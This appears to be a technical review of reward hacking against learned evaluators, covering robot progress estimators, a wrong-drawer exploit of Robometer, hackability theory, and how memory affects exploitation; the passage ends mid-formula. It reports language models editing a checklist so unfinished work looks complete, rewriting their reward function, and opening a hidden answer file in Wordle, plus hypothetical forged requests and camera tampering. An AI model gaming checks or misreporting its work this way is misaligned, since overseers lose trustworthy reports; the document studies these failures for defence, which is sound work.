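A single frame may not show how far a task has progressed. A robot holding a medicine bottle might be about to scan it or might have just finished, and it might have dropped the bottle earlier and picked it up again. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that confirming an apparent grasp may require later frames that show what happens when the robot lifts the object. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, but accidentally switches the stove off again. Labels based on elapsed time cannot represent this setback because they rise with every frame.

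Reversed videos supply some falling progress labels, but they can show physically implausible events. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected recordings of real mistakes for *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of one type of robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. All the recordings end in success, including the 263 that contain mistakes.

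The progress target rises steadily through each stage, falls during an error, and then rises fast enough to reach its normal value by the end of the stage. Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and the target goes from 0.25 to 0.50, rising by 0.0025 per frame. After 40 frames it is 0.35. If an error then lasts 20 frames, the target falls at the same rate to 0.30 and has to rise by 0.005 per frame over the remaining 40. Twenty frames before the end of the stage, it is 0.40. Without the error it would be 0.45, even if the scene looked the same and the same work remained. The target itself is therefore history-dependent, which makes it better suited to monitoring setbacks than to measuring remaining work.

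REMORA, the estimator that Wang and colleagues trained on these targets, receives only the current camera images but keeps features of earlier ones in a fixed-size memory with eight slots per camera. A learned gate controls how much each new image changes the memory. The network then gives a probability to each of 201 progress levels. If 0.3 and 0.7 get about equal probability, their average of 0.5 would match neither stage, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. After an estimate of 0.68, it would pick 0.7.

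The table shows the average error on new recordings, in percentage points of progress. SARM is an earlier estimator that Wang and colleagues trained on the same targets.

| Estimator | Parcels | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| REMORA, using the median instead of the nearest peak | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| Four frames from the last 0.1 seconds, no memory | 1.49 | not tested |
| Four frames from the last 3 seconds, no memory | 1.14 | not tested |
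| SARM | 1.77 | 3.47 |

Choosing the peak nearest to the last estimate nearly halved the error on the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes. The evidence for the memory is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared it with fixed sets of frames only on the parcel task, where one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake, and it did only slightly better than the three-second set. SARM also ordered the bottle frames slightly better than REMORA. No robot has yet trained on REMORA's estimates, so it is unknown what a learner would do to raise them. Choosing the nearest peak could also carry an early estimation error forward.

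### Opening the wrong drawer

Several groups have seen robots exploit video evaluators. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro quickly found behaviour that the models wrongly scored as successful. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object. The success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

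*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that Robometer has a similar weakness. In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. A run counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

The robot started with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test runs, it opened the middle drawer 88 times, opened the wrong drawer 72 times and failed in some other way 352 times. Each training run then adjusted the policy over 5,040 attempts. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames. The control runs differed only in using the true completion of the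 task as the reward, which the simulator computed from how far the middle drawer was open.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

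Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. The small increase under true completion could be due to chance. Three further runs with each of these two rewards gave the same result. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer training produced 8.3 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6).

The published recipe combines a progress estimate with a success detector. The reward at each step is the estimated progress minus 1, and the episode ends when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, the detector reported success in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of actual successes, and on average it did so earlier for the wrong drawer. The recipe therefore favoured wrong-drawer failures, because ending an episode early avoids further per-step penalties.

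Robometer training raised the success rate, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement. But over the eight runs per reward, it raised the average Robometer score more than training on true completion did (by 0.124 against 0.067) and raised success less (by 10.0 points against 14.5). Skalse and colleagues use this kind of reversal to define hackable rewards.

Luo and colleagues then tested policies from three runs per reward on a physical robot arm, without further training, in 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for the completion-trained ones. Their success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The two rewards differed in wrong-drawer failures by 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

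### How good overall accuracy hid the problem

Before training, Robometer looked accurate overall, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the original policy's runs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. When the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures, Robometer's AUROC was just 0.539.

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) involved the wrong drawer. Against the other 83%, most of which made little progress, Robometer reached 0.914, so

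0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

To find out whether Robometer used the instruction at all, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than videos of it opening the top one (0.60). Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another.

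Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler test. They took 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects and paired each with an instruction that named the other object. Robometer's progress estimate kept rising for 76% of their duration, although it tracked progress almost perfectly when the instruction was right. Errors can also come from wording alone. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reworded instructions without changing their meaning. The larger RoboReward model then gave the same video both failing and passing scores in up to 11% of cases, and one general-purpose model did so in 61%.

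Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of robots trained with it, across three simulated tasks. This is compatible with the drawer result. More accurate reward models may usually produce better robots, but test accuracy can fail to reflect a failure that training makes common, as with the counselling reward model.

### Which outcomes become more common

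Luo and colleagues explain the drawer result with a standard model of training, KL-regularised optimisation. The learner maximises

average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one, and the KL divergence measures how far their behaviour differs. A large β keeps the trained policy close to the original. The policy that maximises this expression gives each trajectory τ with score r(τ) the probability

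π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all trajectories, even if successful trajectories score higher on average than it does.

The table applies the formula to the drawer task with an illustrative value of β = 0.5. For simplicity, every run gets the average score for its outcome.

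| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score far above the overall average of 0.32, so training makes both more common and other failures less common. In runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test situations before and after training on Robometer, and found that 302 other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures.

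The formula is only an approximation here, because it can only reweight existing behaviour, not add new behaviour. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores and matched the observed rise in reward, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 points for success and 10.2 for wrong-drawer failures.

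With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most. In a more restricted experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to feed it. Robometer gave many of its top scores to wrong-drawer failures. In two runs with one of the training algorithms, these failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, a decline that a developer would have noticed.

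### A prediction made before training

The rule uses only the original policy's runs, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second simulated task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

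Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more decoy stacks. With the cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so the rule predicted no increase in decoy stacks. A third set-up mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target more clearly than the near-red one, and the rule again predicted no increase.

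All three predictions were correct. Across three training runs per set-up, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first set-up and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Training on true success also removed decoy stacks in the first set-up.

The swapped set-up also shows that the rule's prediction depends on which scores are compared. Decoy stacks scored 0.52 there, well above the average of 0.34 over all runs, so the version of the rule that fits the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Anyone applying the rule has to work out which outcomes the policy can exchange for which others.

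The rule predicted the correct direction in all nine studies of this kind, and seven of those predictions came before training. Using it as a check requires labeling and scoring 120 to 512 runs of the original policy, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in one training run. But the labels must already include the failure that training will amplify, because an unlabeled failure stays hidden in the average.

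### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed.

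On the original policy's runs, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Three training runs on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. On the physical robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking set-up where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, the decoys disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

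Simpler fixes failed. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not solve the problem. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved more than a millimetre also withheld it from most successes, because 85 of the original policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Under this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 runs.

Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also erases side effects from the images, so a robot that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the middle drawer. The method therefore removes the reward for disturbing other objects but adds no penalty for it.

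### The role of history in these failures

Luo and colleagues show that robots exploit an evaluator that receives several frames, but their study does not show that history dependence is the cause. The last frame already shows which drawer is open. They did not run a fixed-output test, which would keep that frame and change only the earlier ones. Re-rendering changes all eight frames, so it cannot show whether the exploit depends on the earlier frames or on the last frame alone.

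Another of their results suggests that this kind of exploit does not require history. They also trained with scores from LIV, an older evaluator that compares only the final frame with the instruction. In four stacking experiments with a blue decoy, where training again only chose among noise sequences, the number of decoy stacks rose from 15–21 out of 64 to 36–53.

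## Does adding history to the learner's state stop the exploitation?

Adding a record of past events to the learner's state helps if the learner cannot otherwise observe what its score depends on, but it does not change which histories the evaluator rewards. If the evaluator scores some histories too highly, it will still do so, and a learner with a better memory may be better at producing them.

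### What the record changes

Let G₁(τ) be the evaluator's score for a trajectory τ and G₂(τ) its intended value. Call the difference, G₁(τ) − G₂(τ), the overpayment. The argument has four steps:

1. The record only restates what has already happened. Every trajectory therefore keeps its score, its intended value and its overpayment.
2. A policy that receives the record can ignore it, so every policy that was available before is still available.
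3. The best attainable score therefore cannot fall.
4. The intended value of the best-scoring policy can rise or fall, because training selects policies by G₁ alone.

For any policy, averaging over trajectories gives J₂ = J₁ − average excess score, where the excess score is the evaluator's score minus the intended value. When the record leads the learner to a new policy, the average intended value changes by the gain in average score minus the increase in average excess score. If the evaluator's scores always match the intended values, the excess score is always zero and a record can only help.

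A learner that sees a good record of the history can score as well as one that sees the full history. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a record of the reward earned so far. For any policy that uses the whole history, there is a second policy that sees only the augmented state (the current state plus the record) and picks each action as often as the first policy does in that augmented state. The next augmented state depends only on the current one and the action, so both policies visit the augmented states with the same probabilities and earn the same average score.

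Adding history to the learner's state may not stop the exploitation, because the added history can omit relevant facts. Suppose the coffee robot, on its way to the desk, can tell the judge that someone asked for coffee. The judge's score then depends on one bit, whether the transcript mentions a request, and a forged request sets that bit just as a real one does. Adding the bit to the state makes the score Markovian, but the state still omits what matters to the office, which is whether anyone actually asked for coffee.

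### The coffee robot with a memory

As before, half of the coffee robot's rounds begin with a request, and a delivery is worth 1 to the office after a request and −0.2 otherwise. The table compares four judges that differ only in how they treat the robot's claim that someone asked. "Memory" is one reliable bit that records whether the lamp was on.

| Effect of the claim | Best-scoring policy without memory | Score | Intended value | Best-scoring policy with memory | Score | Intended value |
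|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | always deliver | 0.40 | 0.40 | deliver only after a request | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halves the penalty for unrequested coffee | always deliver and claim | 0.45 | 0.40 | deliver only after a request | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counts as a request | always deliver and claim | 1.00 | 0.40 | always deliver and claim | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Counts as a request, but scores −1 if there was a real one too | always deliver in silence | 0.40 | 0.40 | deliver in silence after a request, otherwise deliver and claim | 1.00 | 0.25 |

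With the first judge, the robot's only problem is its missing memory, and the record solves it.

With the third judge, the robot can forge a request. It then scores 1.0 while the office gets 0.4, with or without memory, because the best-scoring policy doesn't depend on whether the lamp was on. An honest robot would get the office 0.4 without memory and 0.5 with it, so the exploit leaves the office worse off only when the robot has memory.

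Memory does stop an exploit with the second judge. For a robot that cannot tell the two kinds of round apart, forging raises the score from 0.40 to 0.45. A robot with memory scores 0 for taking back an unrequested cup and −0.1 for delivering it with a false claim, so it takes the cup back. The excess reward is still available, but honest work now scores higher.

In the last row, where each false claim costs the office a further 0.3 because someone gets billed for the coffee, memory makes the outcome worse. A robot without memory cannot profit from false claims, since they score −1 in half of all rounds and 1 in the other half. A robot with memory can limit them to rounds when nobody asked. Its score rises by 0.6, but the overpayment rises by 0.75, so the office loses 0.15.

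### More policies, more reversals

This holds more generally under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a pair of rewards hackable if the score and the intended value rank some two policies in opposite order. Adding a record of history to the learner's state makes more policies available and removes none, so a hackable pair stays hackable. The added policies can also make a previously unhackable pair hackable.

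Under the third judge, a robot that has no memory and does not randomise has three policies: take the cup back (score 0, intended value 0), deliver in silence (0.4 and 0.4), and deliver with a claim (1.0 and 0.4). No switch between them raises the score and lowers the intended value, so the pair of score and intended value is unhackable. Memory adds the policy of delivering only after a request (0.5 and 0.5). Switching from that policy to always claiming raises the score to 1.0 and lowers the intended value to 0.4, so the pair becomes hackable.

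Skalse and colleagues had a theorem that, for any such finite set of policies and any reward, there is a second reward that ranks the policies differently, is not constant, and still forms an unhackable pair with the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These points must not all lie on one straight line.

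A set of two policies, A and B, violates the condition. A reward can rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them, so a second reward must agree with the first, reverse it, or tie the two policies. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor. The robot's three memoryless policies meet the condition because each takes a different action at the desk.

The guarantee does not hold for larger sets. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set that contains an open region of policies, meaning some policy and all slight variations in its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This is true even if the set includes only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the same theorem differently. Unless two rewards always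 agree, some small change to some policy raises one and lowers the other.

Randomising makes the robot's rewards hackable even when the robot has no memory. Switching from always delivering in silence to delivering with a claim in 90% of rounds raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers the intended value from 0.4 to 0.36.

The proof is short for policies that can use the whole history, which Skalse and colleagues call non-stationary. Suppose two rewards, the evaluator's score and the designers' intended value, are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy must then be best under both, and some policy worst under both. Say the best is worth 1 under each reward and the worst is worth 0, and a third policy has a score of 0.7 and an intended value of 0.4. A learner with memory can toss a biased coin at the start of the episode, then follow the best policy with probability 0.55 and the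 worst one otherwise. This mixture is worth 0.55 under both rewards. Switching from it to the third policy raises the score to 0.7 and lowers the intended value to 0.4, so the pair was hackable after all. This contradiction is avoidable only if every policy has the same position on both scales.

A learner without memory generally cannot use this mixture, because it has no record of how the coin landed. The proof requires only that the value of a coin toss between two policies be the weighted average of their values. It therefore also works for scores that depend on history, although Skalse and colleagues limit their paper to Markovian rewards and finite environments. If the record is finite, many history-dependent scores also fall within those limits, because they become Markovian in the product of the environment and the reward machine.

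A hackable reward may never be hacked, because the learner may not find the policies that reverse the order. The definition of hackability also includes cases where the loss is tiny. But adding memory alone neither restricts the available policies nor limits the optimisation, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires one or the other.

### Giving the policy the reward model's memory

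The closest direct experiment is by Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They trained reward models on whole trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. The models were recurrent networks that carried a hidden state of two numbers from step to step. At each step, the network updated these numbers and calculated a reward from them. The learner received this reward, with the two numbers appended to its own observation.

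In four of the tasks, an agent had to reach a treasure zone and could observe only its position. The fifth was a version of Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft simulation. A program with the true reward function supplied the labels. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's total reward for a model without memory and the best recurrent design overall. The Lunar Lander errors are on a different scale.

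| Task | What the reward depends on | Error without memory | Error with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | where the treasure zone has drifted | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | whether the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | how long the agent has spent charging | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | whether the craft has spent 50 steps on its pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

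The researchers then trained agents in three kinds of set-up:

- the true reward, with the true record of the past
- the true reward, with no record
- a learned reward, with the hidden state of the model that produced it

Early and colleagues graded all the agents by the true reward. Agents without a record did poorly. Agents trained with the best recurrent model came closest to those with the true reward and record, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, the craft had to rest on its pad, then take off and hover. All three recurrent designs produced agents that earned the full 49 points for resting. Agents trained with the best design also earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while those trained with the other two almost never earned any. They suggest that the learned hidden state was easier to use than the true one, and that some errors in the learned reward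 may have helped.

The experiment shows that a learned record can make up for missing memory, but not whether the record affects exploitation, because no agent trained on a learned reward without the hidden state. The results also do not compare an agent's learned score with its true return during training, so the agents that failed to hover may have been earning high scores for something else, or may have failed to learn.

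One test did reveal a history that the reward model scores too highly. In the Key task, the treasure gives 1 point per step, but only after the agent has collected the key. Early and colleagues steered an agent by hand into the treasure zone without the key and left it there. The model's hidden state drifted until it matched the state for an agent with the key. They suspect this happened because few trajectories in the training data stayed long in the zone without the key.

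A policy that received this hidden state would have all the information it needed to predict the reward model's next score, but its information about the key would be wrong. The score would be Markovian, but the policy could still get undeserved points by waiting in the treasure zone. This test does not show that a trained policy would find the flaw, because people chose the route.

In the same paper, Early and colleagues ask what a learner should do with a record of a rater's biases. They imagine an agent that plans holidays, trains on customers' star ratings, and learns that the ratings follow the peak-end rule. Suppose the budget allows either five days worth 5 points each or four days worth 1 and one worth 9. The first holiday is worth 25 in total and gets a rating of 5. If the best day comes last, the second is worth only 13 but gets a rating of 9. The agent has to know which day it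 is to put the best day last, so the record makes the higher rating possible. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should take advantage of such a bias.

A policy that takes the evaluator's memory as input also depends on it after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose state includes the rewards it has collected needs the reward signal, or a learned model of it, for as long as it operates.

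### Records that the agent can influence

The learner's record of history comes from detectors, which make mistakes. One response is to store a probability for each possible state of the reward machine. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this with an agent that digs for gold and has only an unreliable model of which squares contain it. Digging twice in the same square should not make the agent more confident that it has found gold, because the square either contains gold or does not. A method that treated every dig as fresh evidence performed poorly overall, while one that accounted for the connection between digs was much more robust to errors. All the methods were close to optimal when the detector was perfect.

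In that experiment, the faulty record misled the policy. The problem would be more serious if the reward came from the same record, as it does in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where the reward for a step is an average over the machine's possible transitions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose finding gold gives a reward of 1 and the detector gives a square a 30% chance of containing it. If each dig counts as fresh evidence, the first earns 0.3. The second earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because the record still gives a 70% chance that the agent has no gold, and the third earns about 0.15. Ten digs in one square earn 0.97 in total, although the expected amount of gold is still 0.3.

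This reward depends only on the agent's position, its action and the current probabilities, so it is Markovian once the probabilities are part of the state. But the agent can still earn more reward by digging repeatedly in the same hole, though neither paper reports an agent that did this. A better rule for updating the probabilities removes the incentive, because a second dig in the same hole then earns no reward.

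### Learners that could already read everything

Exploits in the training of language models provide indirect evidence that adding history does not stop the exploitation, because the text that determined the score was already part of the learner's state. The maths models of Cheng and colleagues and of Rahman and colleagues had every step they had written as input, yet they learned to stop after planning, merge their steps or append solved problems. The counselling model of Baldo and colleagues had the whole conversation as input and still developed habits that its reward model overrated.

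These cases show that a full view of the history is not enough to prevent exploitation. They don't show how much it matters, because none of the studies trained a matching model with part of the history hidden. Seeing the full text is also different from seeing the evaluator's internal state, so a policy may have all the information that determines its score and still have to learn by trial how the evaluator uses it. Access to the internal state would make this easier to learn, which would help the policy find exploits as well as do honest work. A history-state critic would also help with both, because it predicts the evaluator's score more accurately whether or not the score is deserved.

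### Memory that helps an agent find and repeat an exploit

Agents can also use memory to look for exploits. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues studied this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024). A language model attempted a task, received its reward and, if the reward was low, wrote a reflection on how to do better. It then tried again with all its earlier attempts and reflections in its context, but with its weights unchanged. In one task, the only way to earn a high reward was to edit a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.

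GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with memory. More attempts per run cannot explain the difference. With no cases in 10,000, the true rate per attempt is unlikely to exceed 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. More capable models found the exploit more often, in up to 97% of runs. The prompts pushed the models toward it by asking for a higher reward in a task where honest work could not earn one. No model in these runs discovered how to rewrite its own reward function, the most extreme exploit in the set.

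McKee-Reid and colleagues also used the successful attempts as training data. They trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of such tasks, then tested it on single attempts without memory of earlier ones. In two of three training runs with data from the reflective method, the model rewrote its reward function, though very rarely. It never did so after training on data from single attempts, but two of those three runs ended early because they had produced too few successful examples. The result suggests that an exploit found with the help of memory can persist in the weights when the model no longer has access to that memory.

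A more recent paper, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), introduces a set of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Each game comes with a simulated file system that contains a planted shortcut. A program records whenever the agent uses the shortcut, so no judge has to decide whether the agent cheated. In the memory experiment, each model played 20 series of ten Wordle games, in which the player has to guess a five-letter word, and kept its full memory of earlier games. One of the files contained the answer.

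Of the five models tested, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the answer file at some point, and Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did. The models that used the file often did so only after several games, some won and some lost. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. In one later game, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the file it had decrypted in the previous game and discussed whether the same approach would work.

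All series for a given model began with the same weights and instructions, so the memory of earlier games is the most likely reason one use led to more, but the experiment does not show how the memory had this effect. A model with the file's location in memory can skip the search, and Roth and colleagues found in another test that models cheated less when the file was harder to find. A record of its own earlier cheating may also make a model more likely to cheat. A comparison in which the model has no record of earlier games but is given the file's location would help separate these explanations.

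Some of the file reading may have been innocent exploration, since the standard Wordle instructions did not forbid opening other files, but that explains repeated use less well. In a separate test with single games, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not end it.

In both studies, the score was Markovian even without the memory, since the result of a Wordle game does not depend on earlier games. The experiments are therefore not strict tests of history-state augmentation, but they show that a longer record can help an agent find and return to a flaw in its evaluation.

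### The case for adding the record anyway

The learner should still have a record of its history when the task requires one. Early and colleagues' agents did poorly without one even when the reward was exactly right, and Kar and colleagues' learned summaries improved results on tasks where the reward could be trusted. A record can also remove an exploit that was attractive only because the learner could not do the intended task well, as with the second judge in the coffee table.

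A record can also help developers diagnose the problem. In a test environment, they may be able to add a perfect reward-machine state to the learner's observations, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes. They can then retrain the learner and measure its intended value separately. If the unwanted behaviour disappears and the intended value rises, missing memory was at least part of the cause. If the score is high but the intended value stays low, developers need to examine the evaluator. A low score even with the record suggests an ordinary learning difficulty, such as rewards that are too rare.

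The strongest argument for an explicit record is that people can inspect it. The coffee robot's reward machine fits in a table of five rows, and anyone who reads it can see that a false "request" event would lead to a reward of 1. Early and colleagues found the flaw in the Key task by moving the agent along a chosen route and plotting the two numbers in the model's hidden state. They could limit the hidden state to two numbers because they had designed the tasks and knew that two were enough. A large judge's hidden state has many thousands of numbers, so plotting them would not reveal such a flaw as easily.

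## Should a judge see the full history, the end state or a structured record?

Developers decide what evidence the evaluator receives, as well as what the learner can remember. The evaluator can receive the end state alone, the full history or a short record of events, and each choice blocks some exploits while allowing others.

If the coffee robot's judge receives only a photograph of the desk at the end of each round, nothing the robot says along the way can affect its score. But the photograph does not show whether anyone asked for the coffee, whether the robot broke a vase on the way, or whether it held a picture of a cup in front of the camera. An end state may also not show the order of events. In one simulated task from *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), the agent must pick up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one. Each box disappears when the agent picks it up, so the room contains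 the same objects afterwards whatever the order.

A judge that sees the full history has evidence about all of these things. But much of the extra material comes from the learner, including the robot's false claim that someone asked for coffee.

### Why a longer history can expose tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse the camera trick in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and distinguish it from changing the reward function itself, which needs different defences. They propose protecting against corrupted observations by basing the reward on the whole history, or on a belief about the true state, instead of the latest observation.

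One way to build such a reward is to average the true reward R(s) over the states that are possible after a history h of observations and actions:

R̃(h) = Σ P(s | h) R(s)

Suppose coffee on the desk is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that a colleague has already left some there. The robot holds up its picture of a full cup. A reward based only on the latest image is 1. But the full history includes the robot holding up the picture, so the image is no evidence about the desk. The probability of coffee stays at 10%, and a reward based on the history is 0.1.

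If the probabilities are correct, R̃ has the same average as the true reward for every policy. Tampering can then raise the expected score only if it also raises the expected true reward. The same reasoning applies to the terminal log that hid a failed CUDA installation. A judge that also read the agent's commands could infer that a suppressed attempt with no success message had failed, and could score it −5.

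This argument requires correct probabilities for the strange histories that a tampering agent produces, but a learned evaluator is trained mostly on ordinary ones. The history must also contain some trace of the tampering, and it may not if the agent writes its own log or if the tampering happened before the log began. With a belief-based reward, if training for reward can change the belief as well as the actions, the learner may score well by becoming overconfident that the coffee has arrived. The belief therefore needs separate training for accuracy.

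### Judges that check the result themselves

Agents that operate phones and computers often leave evidence that no screenshot shows. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying state as including files, databases and network state. Even a judge that sees the full trajectory may lack the decisive fact if the agent never opened the page that shows it.

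The evaluator ProRe, from Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, therefore looks for evidence of its own. If the task is to take two photos, it works as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model reads the instruction and writes a checking task, such as finding the newly taken photos, with an expected result.
2. After the original agent finishes, a second agent carries out the check on the device.
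3. The second agent summarises the original run and its own findings as short claims.
4. The language model compares the two sets of claims and decides whether the task succeeded.

Checking whether a task was completed is usually easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. In one example, the agent had moved a file correctly, but a similarly named file on the final screen misled a judge that read only the trajectory. ProRe looked in the destination folder and found the right file.

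Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine such checks with a closer reading of the trajectory. Their evaluator, VAGEN, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits its plans. If the result is unclear, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. If that isn't enough, it runs commands or operates the computer itself.

They compared VAGEN with other evaluators on 361 desktop tasks, using benchmark scripts corrected by human reviewers to determine the true outcomes. The stronger of the two agents was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also powered all the evaluators. The weaker was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for operating graphical interfaces.

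| Evidence or evaluator | Accuracy, stronger agent | Accuracy, weaker agent | Failures among the weaker agent's accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% | 32% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 82.2% | 23% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% | 23% |
| Last 15 screenshots, actions and the agent's text | 84.7% | 85.3% | 25% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% | 20% |
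| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% | 12% |

Judges clearly did better with more history than with the final screenshot alone. The effect of the agent's own text is less certain. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop from 86.7% to 85.3% to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning, but that drop is about five runs. They also found that the judge in the fourth row became less accurate as runs grew longer, while VAGEN's accuracy stayed steady.

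Even when VAGEN could make direct checks, access to the trajectory improved its accuracy. Measured against the uncorrected scripts, its accuracy on the stronger agent's runs was 83.1%. This fell to 80.5% without access to earlier screenshots and to 78.5% without any tools for acting on the computer.

When most runs fail, accuracy alone can make an evaluator look better than it is. In ProRe's tests, one agent succeeded in 7.9% of tasks. Several judges reached about 93% accuracy on its runs, but a judge that rejected every run would have reached 92.1%. ProRe reached 96.5% on the same runs and averaged 93.7% over three agents.

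For training, it matters more how many accepted runs are failures. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the evaluator is right with probability a on successes and failures alike, the share of accepted runs that are real successes is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

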